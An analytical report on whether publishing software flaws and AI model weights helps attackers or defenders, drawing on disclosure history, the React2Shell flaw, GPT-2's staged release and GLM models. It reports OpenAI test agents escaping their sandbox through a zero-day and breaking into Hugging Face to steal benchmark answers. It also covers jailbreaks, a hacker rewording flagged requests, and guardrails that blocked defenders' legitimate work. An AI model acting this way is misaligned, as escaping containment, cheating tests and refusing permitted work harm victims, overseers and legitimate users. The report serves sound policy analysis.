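# Does open release favor attackers or defenders? The evidence from software vulnerability disclosure

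## Two release decisions: publishing a software flaw and publishing a model

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do what it should not. Disclosing it means telling the maker who can repair it, the organizations that run the software, or the public. A description that helps the maker repair the flaw also helps an attacker use it, so security researchers have argued for decades over how much to publish, to whom and how soon. AI developers had a similar argument in 2019 over whether to release a model that could write convincing text. The argument matters more now that models can find vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them.

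### The life of one vulnerability

The React2Shell flaw is a good example because most of its dates are public. React is a free library that developers use to build websites. The project's notice, React (2025), lists four versions, starting with 19.0, in which the flaw let a stranger run commands on a website's server without logging in. The flaw originated when someone wrote the faulty code and the project released it.

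A security researcher, Lachlan Davidson, found the flaw and reported it privately on November 29, 2025 to Meta, the company where React began. Meta's staff confirmed it the next day. By December 1 the developers had a fix, which they tested with hosting companies while putting temporary defenses in place. On December 3 the project published the patch and the announcement together. A patch changes software to remove a vulnerability, and it protects only the systems where someone installs it. The announcement identified the flaw as CVE-2025-55182. A CVE is the standard public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability.

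Attackers now had something to work with, but not yet an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, dated the first genuine public exploit to about 30 hours after the announcement and released his own several hours later. Fakes had circulated earlier. Yet Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* records scanning and attempted attacks within hours of the announcement. Cloudflare can detect such activity early because it filters traffic for a great many websites. These first attackers had presumably written their own code or were using the fakes.

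*Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's national coordination center for computer emergencies, JPCERT/CC, describes a server that had intruders inside it two days after the vulnerability was disclosed. Several groups broke into the same server over the next two days. Its owner learned of the break-ins only when a user noticed the defaced website. On this record, React2Shell was an n-day, a vulnerability that attackers use after its public disclosure, rather than a zero-day, which they use before.

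The last stage is the slowest, because thousands of separate administrators have to act. Estimates of the share of systems still at risk depend a good deal on who is counting and how. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet for exposed machines, first counted 77,664 addresses open to the flaw and only 28,964 by December 7, according to CyberInsider, an apparent fall of 63% in a few days. But on December 12 ThaiCERT (2025) relayed a wider Shadowserver count of over 165,000 addresses, more than half of them still unpatched. That would leave over 80,000 exposed, more than the first scan found.

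The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and its installation on users' systems. It can open before the flaw is announced. Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux operating system, was reported privately on March 23, 2026, fixed in the public source code on April 1, and announced on April 29, and a working exploit appeared within a day of the announcement (UCLA, 2026). Anyone reading the Linux code closely could have seen the fix four weeks before most administrators heard that they needed it. This early visibility matters more than it used to. In *Policy and Disclosure*, written for Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, Silvanovich (2026) calls zero time from patch to exploit a reasonable, though imperfect, model of what attackers can now do with AI.

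React2Shell followed the usual order, in which the vendor's fix is available before the public hears of the flaw. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures*, a 2024 analysis of such timelines, found this order in 78% of cases, with the public hearing about 17 days after the fix on average. React2Shell's dates are far more complete than usual. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks and found a publication date for 98%, a patch date for 15.7%, and the date on which someone told the vendor for none. Most of its attack dates are the days on which a catalog listed the flaw, which can be years after the first attack.

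They also found that one of their data collectors had logged the publication of exploit code as an attack, an error that produced 40% of the attack dates in their first measurement. Other studies that count "exploits" could make the same mistake. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) treats public exploit code as a measure of the supply of attack technology and exploitation as a measure of its use, and notes that many flaws with public exploit code are never used in an attack.

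### Whom to tell, and when

Someone who finds a vulnerability can keep it secret. Spies and criminals do this to exploit it, and a vendor may do it hoping nobody else will notice. Full disclosure means publishing the details at once, whether or not a patch exists. Users can then at least defend themselves or switch the software off, and the vendor has a strong reason to fix the flaw quickly. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days, or when a patch is ready. Davidson's work with Meta and the React team, which took four days, was an unusually quick case of coordinated disclosure.

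The length of that fixed period reflects a guess about how long a flaw will stay secret, and in November 2026 two prominent finders of flaws shortened theirs. Project Zero had given vendors 90 days to produce a patch and then users 30 more to install it. It has dropped the extra 30 days and now publishes everything 90 days after the report. That limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Silvanovich explains that vendors had warned against an immediate cut, which would have put unfixed flaws into attackers' hands. Three days after Project Zero's announcement, the AI company Anthropic, whose models find many vulnerabilities, announced that from January 2027 it would cut its own window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the old norm was based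 on the assumptions that people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug in the meantime.

The two policies differ on one point, whether to withhold full technical details after a patch appears. Anthropic will still withhold them for 30 days, down from 45. Project Zero has dropped this delay, because an attacker can now work out the flaw from the patch and withholding the details only gives users a false sense of secrecy.

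A long wait is dangerous because of rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds a vulnerability that someone already knows. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports a case in which the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a flaw in PHP, the language that runs many websites. Another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. OpenAI drew a five-stage plan from the episode. Under the plan, software distributors, hosting companies and security vendors get notice before the public announcement. They are chosen for their protective role, the time they need to act and their ability to keep the flaw secret, since each added recipient could leak it. The software's maintainers make the final choice. This report calls a period in which selected defenders have a finding, or a model, before the public does a defender-first window.

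### Releasing a model

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. A developer who releases open weights publishes that file, and anyone can download, run and modify it. Under hosted access, the file stays on the developer's servers. Users send requests over the internet, and the developer can log them, refuse them or close an account. Restricted access is limited to users the developer has vetted. Anthropic, for example, adjusts the safeguards on its model Claude for security professionals who apply to its Cyber Verification Program and qualify.

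*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as open if its weights are released, even if the training data and code stay private and the license forbids some uses. Such bans are hard to enforce. Once the weights are out, the developer cannot recall the copies, see how people use them, or stop anyone from training away the model's refusals. This loss of control does not by itself show that a release did harm. To assess harm, Kapoor and colleagues use marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what attackers could already do by other means. If an attacker denied the model could do just as well with a rival's, the rival's model is a substitute and the marginal risk is small.

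Developers can also move from closed to open in stages, which is called a staged release. This works only if the weights don't leak during the closed stages. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, and according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

### How GPT-2 borrowed a phrase

People have discussed models in the vocabulary of software flaws since February 14, 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement, called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using an older name for coordinated disclosure. The announcement cited cybersecurity and biotechnology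 as fields with long practice in such debates. It also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, so OpenAI could expect to gain time at most.

In May OpenAI published a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with partners in AI and security. It released the full weights about nine months after the first announcement. Others had published larger models by then, but OpenAI kept to its plan to give the field a "test case" of a complete staged release.

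*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how both OpenAI and its critics drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published it to show that holding it back was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected in an interview that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, defended his own team's immediate release by citing security researchers, who need dangerous tools in order to guard against them. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these lessons carry over to AI, partly because social habits are harder to fix than code.

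### What "favors defenders" has to mean

Shevlane and Dafoe borrow the term "offense-defense balance" from international relations, where it means the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks". They use it to ask whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps one side more than the other. Answering with evidence requires measuring the number of attacks, the time until a patch exists, the share of systems still exposed, and the loss from each successful attack.

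If A is the number of attacks in a given month, e the share of targets exposed that month and L the loss per success, then

total loss = the sum, over all months, of A × e × L.

The time to a patch affects the total through e, which stays at 100% until a patch is available. A publication favors defenders if the total is lower than it would have been without it.

An invented example shows why counting attacks is not enough. A program has a flaw that one gang knows about. A researcher finds it too but says nothing, so no patch appears. The gang attacks 20 companies a month for a year and always succeeds, at $50,000 a time. Suppose instead that the researcher works with the vendor and publishes the flaw alongside a patch. Copycats launch 400 attacks in the first month, 200 in the second and 100 in the third, then stop. If companies install the patch quickly, 25% are still exposed in the first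 month, 10% in the second and 5% in the third. If they install it slowly, the figures are 60%, 50% and 40%.

| | Attacks | Successful attacks | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret for a year | 240 | 240 | $12 million |
| Published, patch installed quickly | 700 | 125 | $6.25 million |
| Published, patch installed slowly | 700 | 380 | $19 million |

In the quick case, attacks nearly triple but the damage roughly halves. In the slow case, the same 700 attacks do far more damage than the gang did. The break-even exposure is about 34%, at which 700 attacks yield 240 successes. Publishing a month before the patch exists would be worse than either case, because the first 400 attacks would all succeed and cost $20 million by themselves.

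The result depends heavily on two invented assumptions. The first is that a gang already knew of the flaw. If nobody else had known, a year of secrecy would have cost nothing, and publishing would have caused a loss of $6.25 million even in the quick case. The second is that each copycat attack does $50,000 of damage. Copycats may be less skilled than the gang, and if they did only $20,000 of damage each time, publishing would cost $7.6 million even in the slow case, less than secrecy.

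Real figures for these quantities are rough. Cloudflare counted 582 million hits on its React2Shell filters in nine days, but that count includes scans by security firms looking for machines to fix. Losses are even harder to measure. JPCERT/CC listed what the intruders installed on the Japanese server, including cryptocurrency miners and backdoors, but did not estimate the cost of the break-in. For a published model, the sum must also include every flaw that anyone finds with it, even those that defenders patch before an attacker arrives.

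People give three answers to this question. Advocates of open release say that publishing flaws, exploits and model weights helps defenders more, because capable attackers will get the same knowledge and tools anyway and defenders can only fix what they can see and test. Opponents of open weights say that releasing a model able to attack software helps attackers more, because nobody can recall it or monitor its use while patches slowly reach users. Supporters of a defender-first window would give the finding or the model to selected defenders first and to the public later, because they think a head start is worth having even if the secret leaks.

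## The case that open release helps defenders more

The belief that publication helps defenders grew out of a long dispute between security researchers and software companies. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, called the publication of vulnerabilities "information anarchy" and said everyone would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves. The security writer Bruce Schneier replied within weeks in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001). His later essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), is still a good source for the reasoning because it is short and acknowledges the policy's drawbacks.

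Schneier argued that people who want to keep flaws secret wrongly assume that hackers cannot find them unaided and that companies will spend money fixing flaws nobody has heard of. Hackers had already shown that they could find secret flaws. A flaw hurts users far more than the firm that wrote the software, he reasoned, so a sensible firm treats it as a public relations problem, and researchers who want a patch have to make that problem worse. As he remembered it, when researchers reported flaws privately, companies ignored them and sometimes threatened to sue. When researchers announced a flaw but held back the details, companies called it "theoretical". Companies started fixing flaws only after researchers published complete details.

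Publishing a flaw adds few attacks if attackers already have it, and it lowers the share of targets still exposed if the publicity forces the vendor to release a patch. A reader can accept one of these premises and doubt the other, but the case for open release is much weaker with only one.

Schneier granted that full disclosure informs attackers and users at the same time. Securosis, a security research firm, asked fellow supporters in *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure* to admit that the practice "helps script kiddies break into grandma's computer", since new tools had cut the time to write an exploit from months to days or hours. Securosis still favored full disclosure because many vendors would otherwise hide flaws to avoid the cost of patching.

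Schneier also approved of giving the vendor a head start, but said this would remain a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat". He was defending the researcher's power to publish if the vendor did nothing, and that power has no exact counterpart for a model. A researcher can threaten to publish a flaw, then wait while the one company that can repair it works on a fix. Releasing a model that finds flaws puts pressure on every software maker at once, and nobody can ease it for those who are doing their best.

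### From flaws to tools and models

*With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source Software* (2024), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, draws lessons for AI from the long argument over security tools that help both attackers and defenders, such as programs that probe a network for weaknesses. CISA says security professionals generally believe that publishing such tools does more good than harm, partly because adversaries often "will get their hands on tools whether or not they are open sourced". It gave no measurements to support this view.

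It acknowledged the harms, predicting that malicious users would get around many of the protections that developers build into models. To counter attacks on software, it recommended writing software that is less prone to common kinds of flaws. This advice is sensible but works equally well whether weights are open or closed, so it does not help in choosing between them.

CISA also argued that outsiders can study an open model, as they study open-source code, and find its weaknesses or any hidden backdoor. It added that weights published without the training data allow only limited checking. This review protects whoever adopts the model. A hospital is safer running a well-inspected model, but the inspection doesn't stop strangers from using their own copies to attack the hospital.

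Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public, published *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) in response to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations in April 2026. Hugging Face describes software security as a race through four stages: detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating the response and spreading the patch. It argues that many people share this work in an open project, while a closed project depends on a single vendor, and nobody else can step in if that vendor is slow or careless. It adds that keeping code secret protects it less than it used to, since AI can increasingly help outsiders analyze a program without its source code.

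Much of this concerns open code rather than open weights. Open code lets outsiders repair the program, while open weights let them privately run a tool that searches for flaws. In either case, more reviewers should speed up the first three stages, but they can do less to spread the patch, which was the slow part of the React2Shell episode.

Hugging Face also argued that Mythos owed its results to the whole system around the model, including its computing power and the software that directed it. Smaller models in systems built by security experts could perhaps do similar work more cheaply. If so, attackers can build such systems too, and withholding one model would delay them only a little. But by the same reasoning, defenders gain less from receiving any one set of weights, because most of them lack the experts and computers that such systems need.

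Axios (2026), in an article comparing a Chinese model's hacking ability with that of American ones, reports that Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, presented its GLM-5.3 model in August as an "open shield" and said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities, over 1,000 of them serious. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects. These services are useful, but a company can provide them while keeping its weights private. To credit openness, one would need to know how many flaws outsiders found with their own copies of the models and got repaired.

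### Restriction and the defenders left outside

Z.ai published the weights of an earlier model, GLM-5.2, on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI models, judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. About a week after the weights came out, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (2026) that the release had reversed the purpose of restriction.

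Before GLM-5.2, Saxe reasoned, an attacker who used a leading model had to keep fake accounts alive and get around the model's refusals. The provider also logged every request, so an investigation could later expose the attacker's methods and targets. Saxe thought these obstacles had helped to limit attackers' use of AI agents. With GLM-5.2, attackers could train away the refusals and run the model privately on eight high-end chips. Meanwhile, most defenders could not use Mythos, although it ran on servers where staff watched for misuse around the clock. He also asserted, without figures, that defenders had fixed the flaws found by leading models far faster than attackers had exploited new zero-days. He wanted security departments and security vendors to have the best models, even if some attackers also gained access to the hosted versions.

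Saxe's essay is a strong argument for wide access to hosted models, but it is nearly an argument against open weights. If logging did deter attackers, publishing GLM-5.2 removed a working protection, which is what opponents of open weights fear. Saxe could still recommend wide access because the weights were already out. He was also writing a week after attackers got the model, so his claims about how they would use it were predictions.

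Tom Uren, who writes a security policy newsletter, reached a similar conclusion from a different view of the facts. His *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He described a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies using two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Across more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten requests in total. The hacker reworded those, insisted that he had authorization, and got what he wanted. Uren concluded that nobody can tell criminal hacking from legitimate testing without knowing the user's intent.

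This hacker plainly did not feel watched, but he was careless enough to edit his résumé on a machine he had broken into. More professional attackers may well have worried about logs, as Saxe supposed, and one case cannot show how many did. It does show that the guardrails on hosted models, the refusals and filters meant to stop misuse, can let an attacker through. Three weeks later, Hugging Face found that they could also block a defender.

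### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026, in its *Security incident disclosure*, that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The agent got in through the software that processes uploaded datasets, collected credentials and moved among several internal computer clusters over a weekend. The company's monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from noise, flagged the intrusion. Staff fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed law enforcement.

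They then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Questions about a real attack necessarily contain real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on the company's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the sequence of events, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

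Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it. On July 21, OpenAI said that the models were its own (*OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, 2026). It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to find and exploit vulnerabilities. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the filters it uses for customers. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found and used a zero-day vulnerability to get out. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions, and broke in to take them.

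Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on July 27. Its summary, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reports about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, from July 9 to July 13. The only customer content the agent reached was five datasets that appear to relate to the benchmark or a similar one. It also read some operational records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

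Supporters of open models cited the story in their favor. Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue wrote that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", needed powerful models without restrictions (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US guardrails*, 2026). In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng called it "a clear example of why open models actually make cyber defense easier". He also suspected closed-model companies of exaggerating the dangers of open models to hobble their competitors. Hugging Face has a commercial motive too, since its business depends on people sharing models.

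The company was more restrained in its own disclosure, writing that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising other defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack.

This single case shows that hosted models can fail a legitimate defender during an emergency, and that an open-weight model can then do the work. It doesn't show how often this happens, or that GLM-5.2 prevented much harm. Hugging Face credited its monitoring software with the detection and GLM-5.2 only with the analysis, so the benefit it reported was saving investigators some days of work. That can matter a lot while an intruder still has access, but nobody has estimated how much it mattered here.

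By July 21 OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program, which gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models. Doing so two weeks earlier might also have solved the lockout, leaving staff to need GLM-5.2 only to keep their data on their own systems. Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst quoted by AsiaOne, drew this conclusion and suggested that AI companies give different users different levels of access. Reading a log also probably takes a less capable model than writing an exploit. The episode therefore supports having some capable open model available, but it doesn't show that developers should release the models best at attacking.

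The Hugging Face case is also a poor test of whether openness helps small defenders, because Hugging Face is an AI company with its own computers and AI specialists. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). A town council or a small clinic could hardly run a model that size without help. It could pay another company to host the model, but it would then have to send its data to that company.

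Finally, the incident shows only how defenders used open weights, and we don't know from it how many criminals were using GLM-5.2 that month. The attacking models were closed, and their developer had removed their restrictions. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quoted on July 22, believed that an open-weight model from 2025 with the right software around it could have done the same in most networks. If he is right, later releases add little risk for attacks of this kind, but this was his opinion rather than a test result.

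Part of the case for openness is a matter of values. Schneier wanted users to know the risks of what they buy, and someone could share that wish even if publication raised total losses. The rest is factual, and evidence could count against each of these claims:

- Attackers already have the flaw or the capability, or soon will. Researchers can measure the rate of rediscovery, how quickly substitutes appear for a withheld model, and whether attacks rise after a publication.
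- Publicity forces fixes. This requires comparing how long vendors take to patch with and without the threat of publication, and then checking whether users install the patches.
- Many independent reviewers find more. The relevant count is of flaws that outsiders found and got repaired thanks to open code or weights, beyond those that the developer or its hosted users would have caught.
- Restriction leaves small defenders without tools. Providers could publish how often their guardrails block legitimate security work and how long vetting takes, and surveys could establish how many small organizations actually run open models for defense.

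## The case that releasing model weights helps attackers more

Many opponents of open weights accept that openness has worked well for software. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave one of the fullest statements of their case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They granted that openness had brought "substantial net benefits" for most software and most AI so far, but they worried about future models that would match or beat people across a broad range of mental tasks and might let an attacker disrupt electrical grids or financial systems. They wrote that developers should not publish the weights of the most dangerous of these models, "at least not initially", though they thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached that point.

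### Why the lesson from software might not carry over

Seger and colleagues explained why openness usually helps software defenders. Attackers can find flaws without help, so publishing a flaw tells them little. Vendors can usually write a patch that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it.

Following Shevlane and Dafoe, Seger and colleagues argued that much of the argument for open-sourcing software does not apply to highly capable models. Publishing such a model gives attackers knowledge they could not easily have gained alone. Its developer may struggle to find the cause of a bad behavior, because nobody understands well how these models work inside. Fixes are often partial, and companies that have built products on the model may never install them. Seger and colleagues called their conclusion tentative, since the balance varies with the model, its use and the parts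 that the developer releases, but they held that "open-sourcing AI leans towards offense more so than open-sourcing software".

Most of these reasons concern flaws in the model itself, such as a way around its refusals. But attackers will use a model that can hack against other people's software, where the remedy is still an ordinary patch, which Seger and colleagues described as easy to write and deliver. Their argument covers cyberattacks only if patches reach users too slowly. A page later, they provide support for that premise, observing that users of open-source software "more often than not fail to implement patches". That observation fits the React2Shell episode better than their remark about automatic updates. It also counts against publishing flaws, which they had approved of.

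Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI argues that attackers can adapt faster than defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, he points out that a ransomware crew, which locks up a victim's data and demands payment, can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, adds the familiar point that an attacker needs only one way in while a defender must guard them all. That was true long before AI, and defenders have an offsetting advantage, since one patch from the vendor protects everyone who installs it. Zhang also makes a point more specific to AI, which is that today's tools make too many mistakes for defenders to trust them fully in the systems attackers are most likely to target. An attacker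 can try again when a tool fails, but a hospital whose tool breaks a working system has caused the kind of disruption it was trying to prevent.

### What the developer gives up

A company that hosts a model can monitor and ban users, repair the model's safeguards when people find weaknesses, or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these controls when it publishes the weights. This argument doesn't depend on any comparison with software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models and doesn't sell any, made it in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI concluded that releasing models with dangerous capabilities, including hacking, "creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

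Seger and colleagues, who had earlier written that release has no "undo" function, also argued that users have less reason to install safety updates to models than updates to ordinary software. An ordinary update usually makes the user safer, while a safety update to a model usually takes abilities away. An attacker who has found the old version useful for breaking into networks will keep it.

A developer therefore has to learn everything it needs to know before release. The computer scientist David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can prove that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The tests must also cover how other people could modify the model. Developers can do some of this testing. For example, OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models for resistance to tampering before it published them in August 2025.

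Releasing a model's weights lets attackers remove safeguards that the developer built in. A filter that screens the model's answers is often separate software, and anyone running the weights can leave it out. Refusals are part of the model, but further training can remove them. Seger and colleagues thought adding a new dangerous ability was harder, because it takes suitable data, computing power and expertise. They also cited researchers who used two open models to develop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The same prompts worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so releasing one model's weights can help attackers get past the refusals of others.

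In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the government tester CAISI found that the model by default refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten exploit-development tasks that did not state one. CAISI stressed that these tests measured only misuse through prompting, and that people who run the weights themselves can get around the safeguards, however robust they are.

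SaferAI had a similar result, according to The Next Web. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the test. That is a good result for Claude's safeguards, but the refusals also stopped a legitimate user's work, just as refusals had stopped Hugging Face's investigators.

### Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3

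Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find vulnerabilities, and thought it needed some caution. Axios reported that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks of safety testing while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive license, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. After that, the access tiers no longer restricted anyone who could run the model.

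In Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (September 29, 2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found that attackers could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They judged that the model's "lax safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors", but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

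Anthropic competes with Z.ai. It had restricted Claude Mythos Preview on the theory that similar models would soon reach attackers, so GLM-5.3 helped to vindicate that decision. OpenAI, whose president Greg Brockman had warned about such open-weight models in August, has a similar interest. Two outside testers support the claim that GLM-5.3 is capable. On September 17, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading closed ones.

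The conclusion about lax safeguards is weaker than the conclusion about capability. Stronger refusals would have made GLM-5.3 harder to misuse through prompting, but a skilled attacker could still have removed them with further training. For that attacker, publishing the weights mattered far more than the quality of the safeguards. The 64% to 100% range is more relevant to people who would have given up after a few refusals, and it doesn't measure how many real attacks followed.

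### Hosted models leak too

Defenders of open weights reply that criminals can misuse hosted models too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) said that those who had misused its services included suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and spyware sellers, and that determined attackers continuously test its safeguards.

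Opponents answer that a closed developer can fix a jailbreak once it learns of it. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit possible hacking jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 so it can review them. It could write its threat report only because it can see how people use its services. This is a real advantage, but nobody knows how large it is. The report covers only the attackers Anthropic noticed, and the hacker in Uren's account met very few refusals. A fair comparison of hosted and open models would require knowing what share of attackers hosting stops or deters, and developers' logs can reveal only some of those attackers.

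Uren concluded from the leaks, in an article for Lawfare, that governments should prepare for everyone to have a leading hacking model on a desktop computer. He urged them to put more effort into securing their own and companies' systems than into guardrails and export bans. Better security is worth having under any release policy. But leaks and earlier releases put limited capability into circulation, and they do not by themselves show that a developer should publish a stronger model.

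Defenders can also modify open models, and they can remove refusals as easily as attackers can. Besides the privacy that Hugging Face valued, AISI's list of benefits includes adapting a model to a particular task and relying on a version that no provider can change or retire. Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities. AISI and Anthropic don't deny these gains, but they doubt that the gains make up for losing control of a model that is very good at attacking. Nobody has yet measured both sides of that comparison.

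### Who gains most

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model that distinguishes skilled attackers from opportunistic ones. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies or organized criminal groups, may steal a withheld AI model's weights, train a copy on its answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a rival foreign model. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and attack mainly when it becomes cheap and easy. Withholding an AI model delays skilled attackers somewhat and may keep it from opportunistic attackers altogether.

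Suppose that a group finds an adequate substitute at an average rate of λ per year while the developer withholds the model. Commey shows that the capability the group gains from immediate release, measured t years later, is

gain = q × e^(−λt),

where q is how useful the model is to that group. The second factor is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. Commey assumes illustrative rates of 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, and treats the rate for opportunists as close to zero. If the model is equally useful to all three groups, the formula gives these results after one year:

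| Group | Would have had a substitute anyway | Gain from release, as a share of q |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 61% | 39% |
| Ordinary defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 0% | about 100% |

On these assumptions, defenders gain more than skilled attackers, which supports open release, but opportunists gain more than either, which is the best argument against it. The total harm also depends on how many opportunists there are and how much damage each can do.

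Opponents of the argument can say that q is small because the model is much less useful to an unskilled person. Seger and colleagues conceded that few people at the time could run and modify a highly capable model, but expected the number to grow. Running a model costs far less than training one. They estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train, and that anyone could run it for 0.2 to 6 cents per 750-word prompt. An attacker may need to find only one critical vulnerability.

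More recent figures also support this case. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.2, so it needs less hardware. AISI estimated that one long attempt at attacking a simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, at advertised prices. These estimates are for attempts, not successful break-ins, and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

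The assumption that opportunists have no route other than open weights also seems too strong, since Uren's hacker had modest skills and used hosted models. An attacker like him gains most from open weights if hosted models reliably refuse him, so better safeguards on closed models increase the effect of releasing an equally capable open one.

Removable safeguards may still be worth including for the same reason. Commey assumes that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though skilled attackers remove them, and that they add some friction for legitimate users. The figure is illustrative and may be too high, since one skilled person can remove the refusals and publish the altered model for everyone else.

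Commey also compared release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under the developer's control was the best policy in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities, but they show that the best policy depends heavily on the level of opportunistic misuse, which nobody has measured well.

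Dividing attackers into two groups is probably too simple. Zhang describes them by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and how long they can wait. A model can supply much of the skill and knowledge but little of the rest. Saxe describes a criminal economy of access brokers, payment services and weapons markets, most of which "isn't bottlenecked by any one task", and expects private AI agents to help with many tasks at once. If he is right, the largest gains may go to established gangs that have money and servers but lack good exploit writers. Zhang finds that developers often don't state which attackers they have in mind when they test a model, and a test that assumes an expert user will miss much of what such a gang would gain.

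## The case for giving defenders access first and the public later

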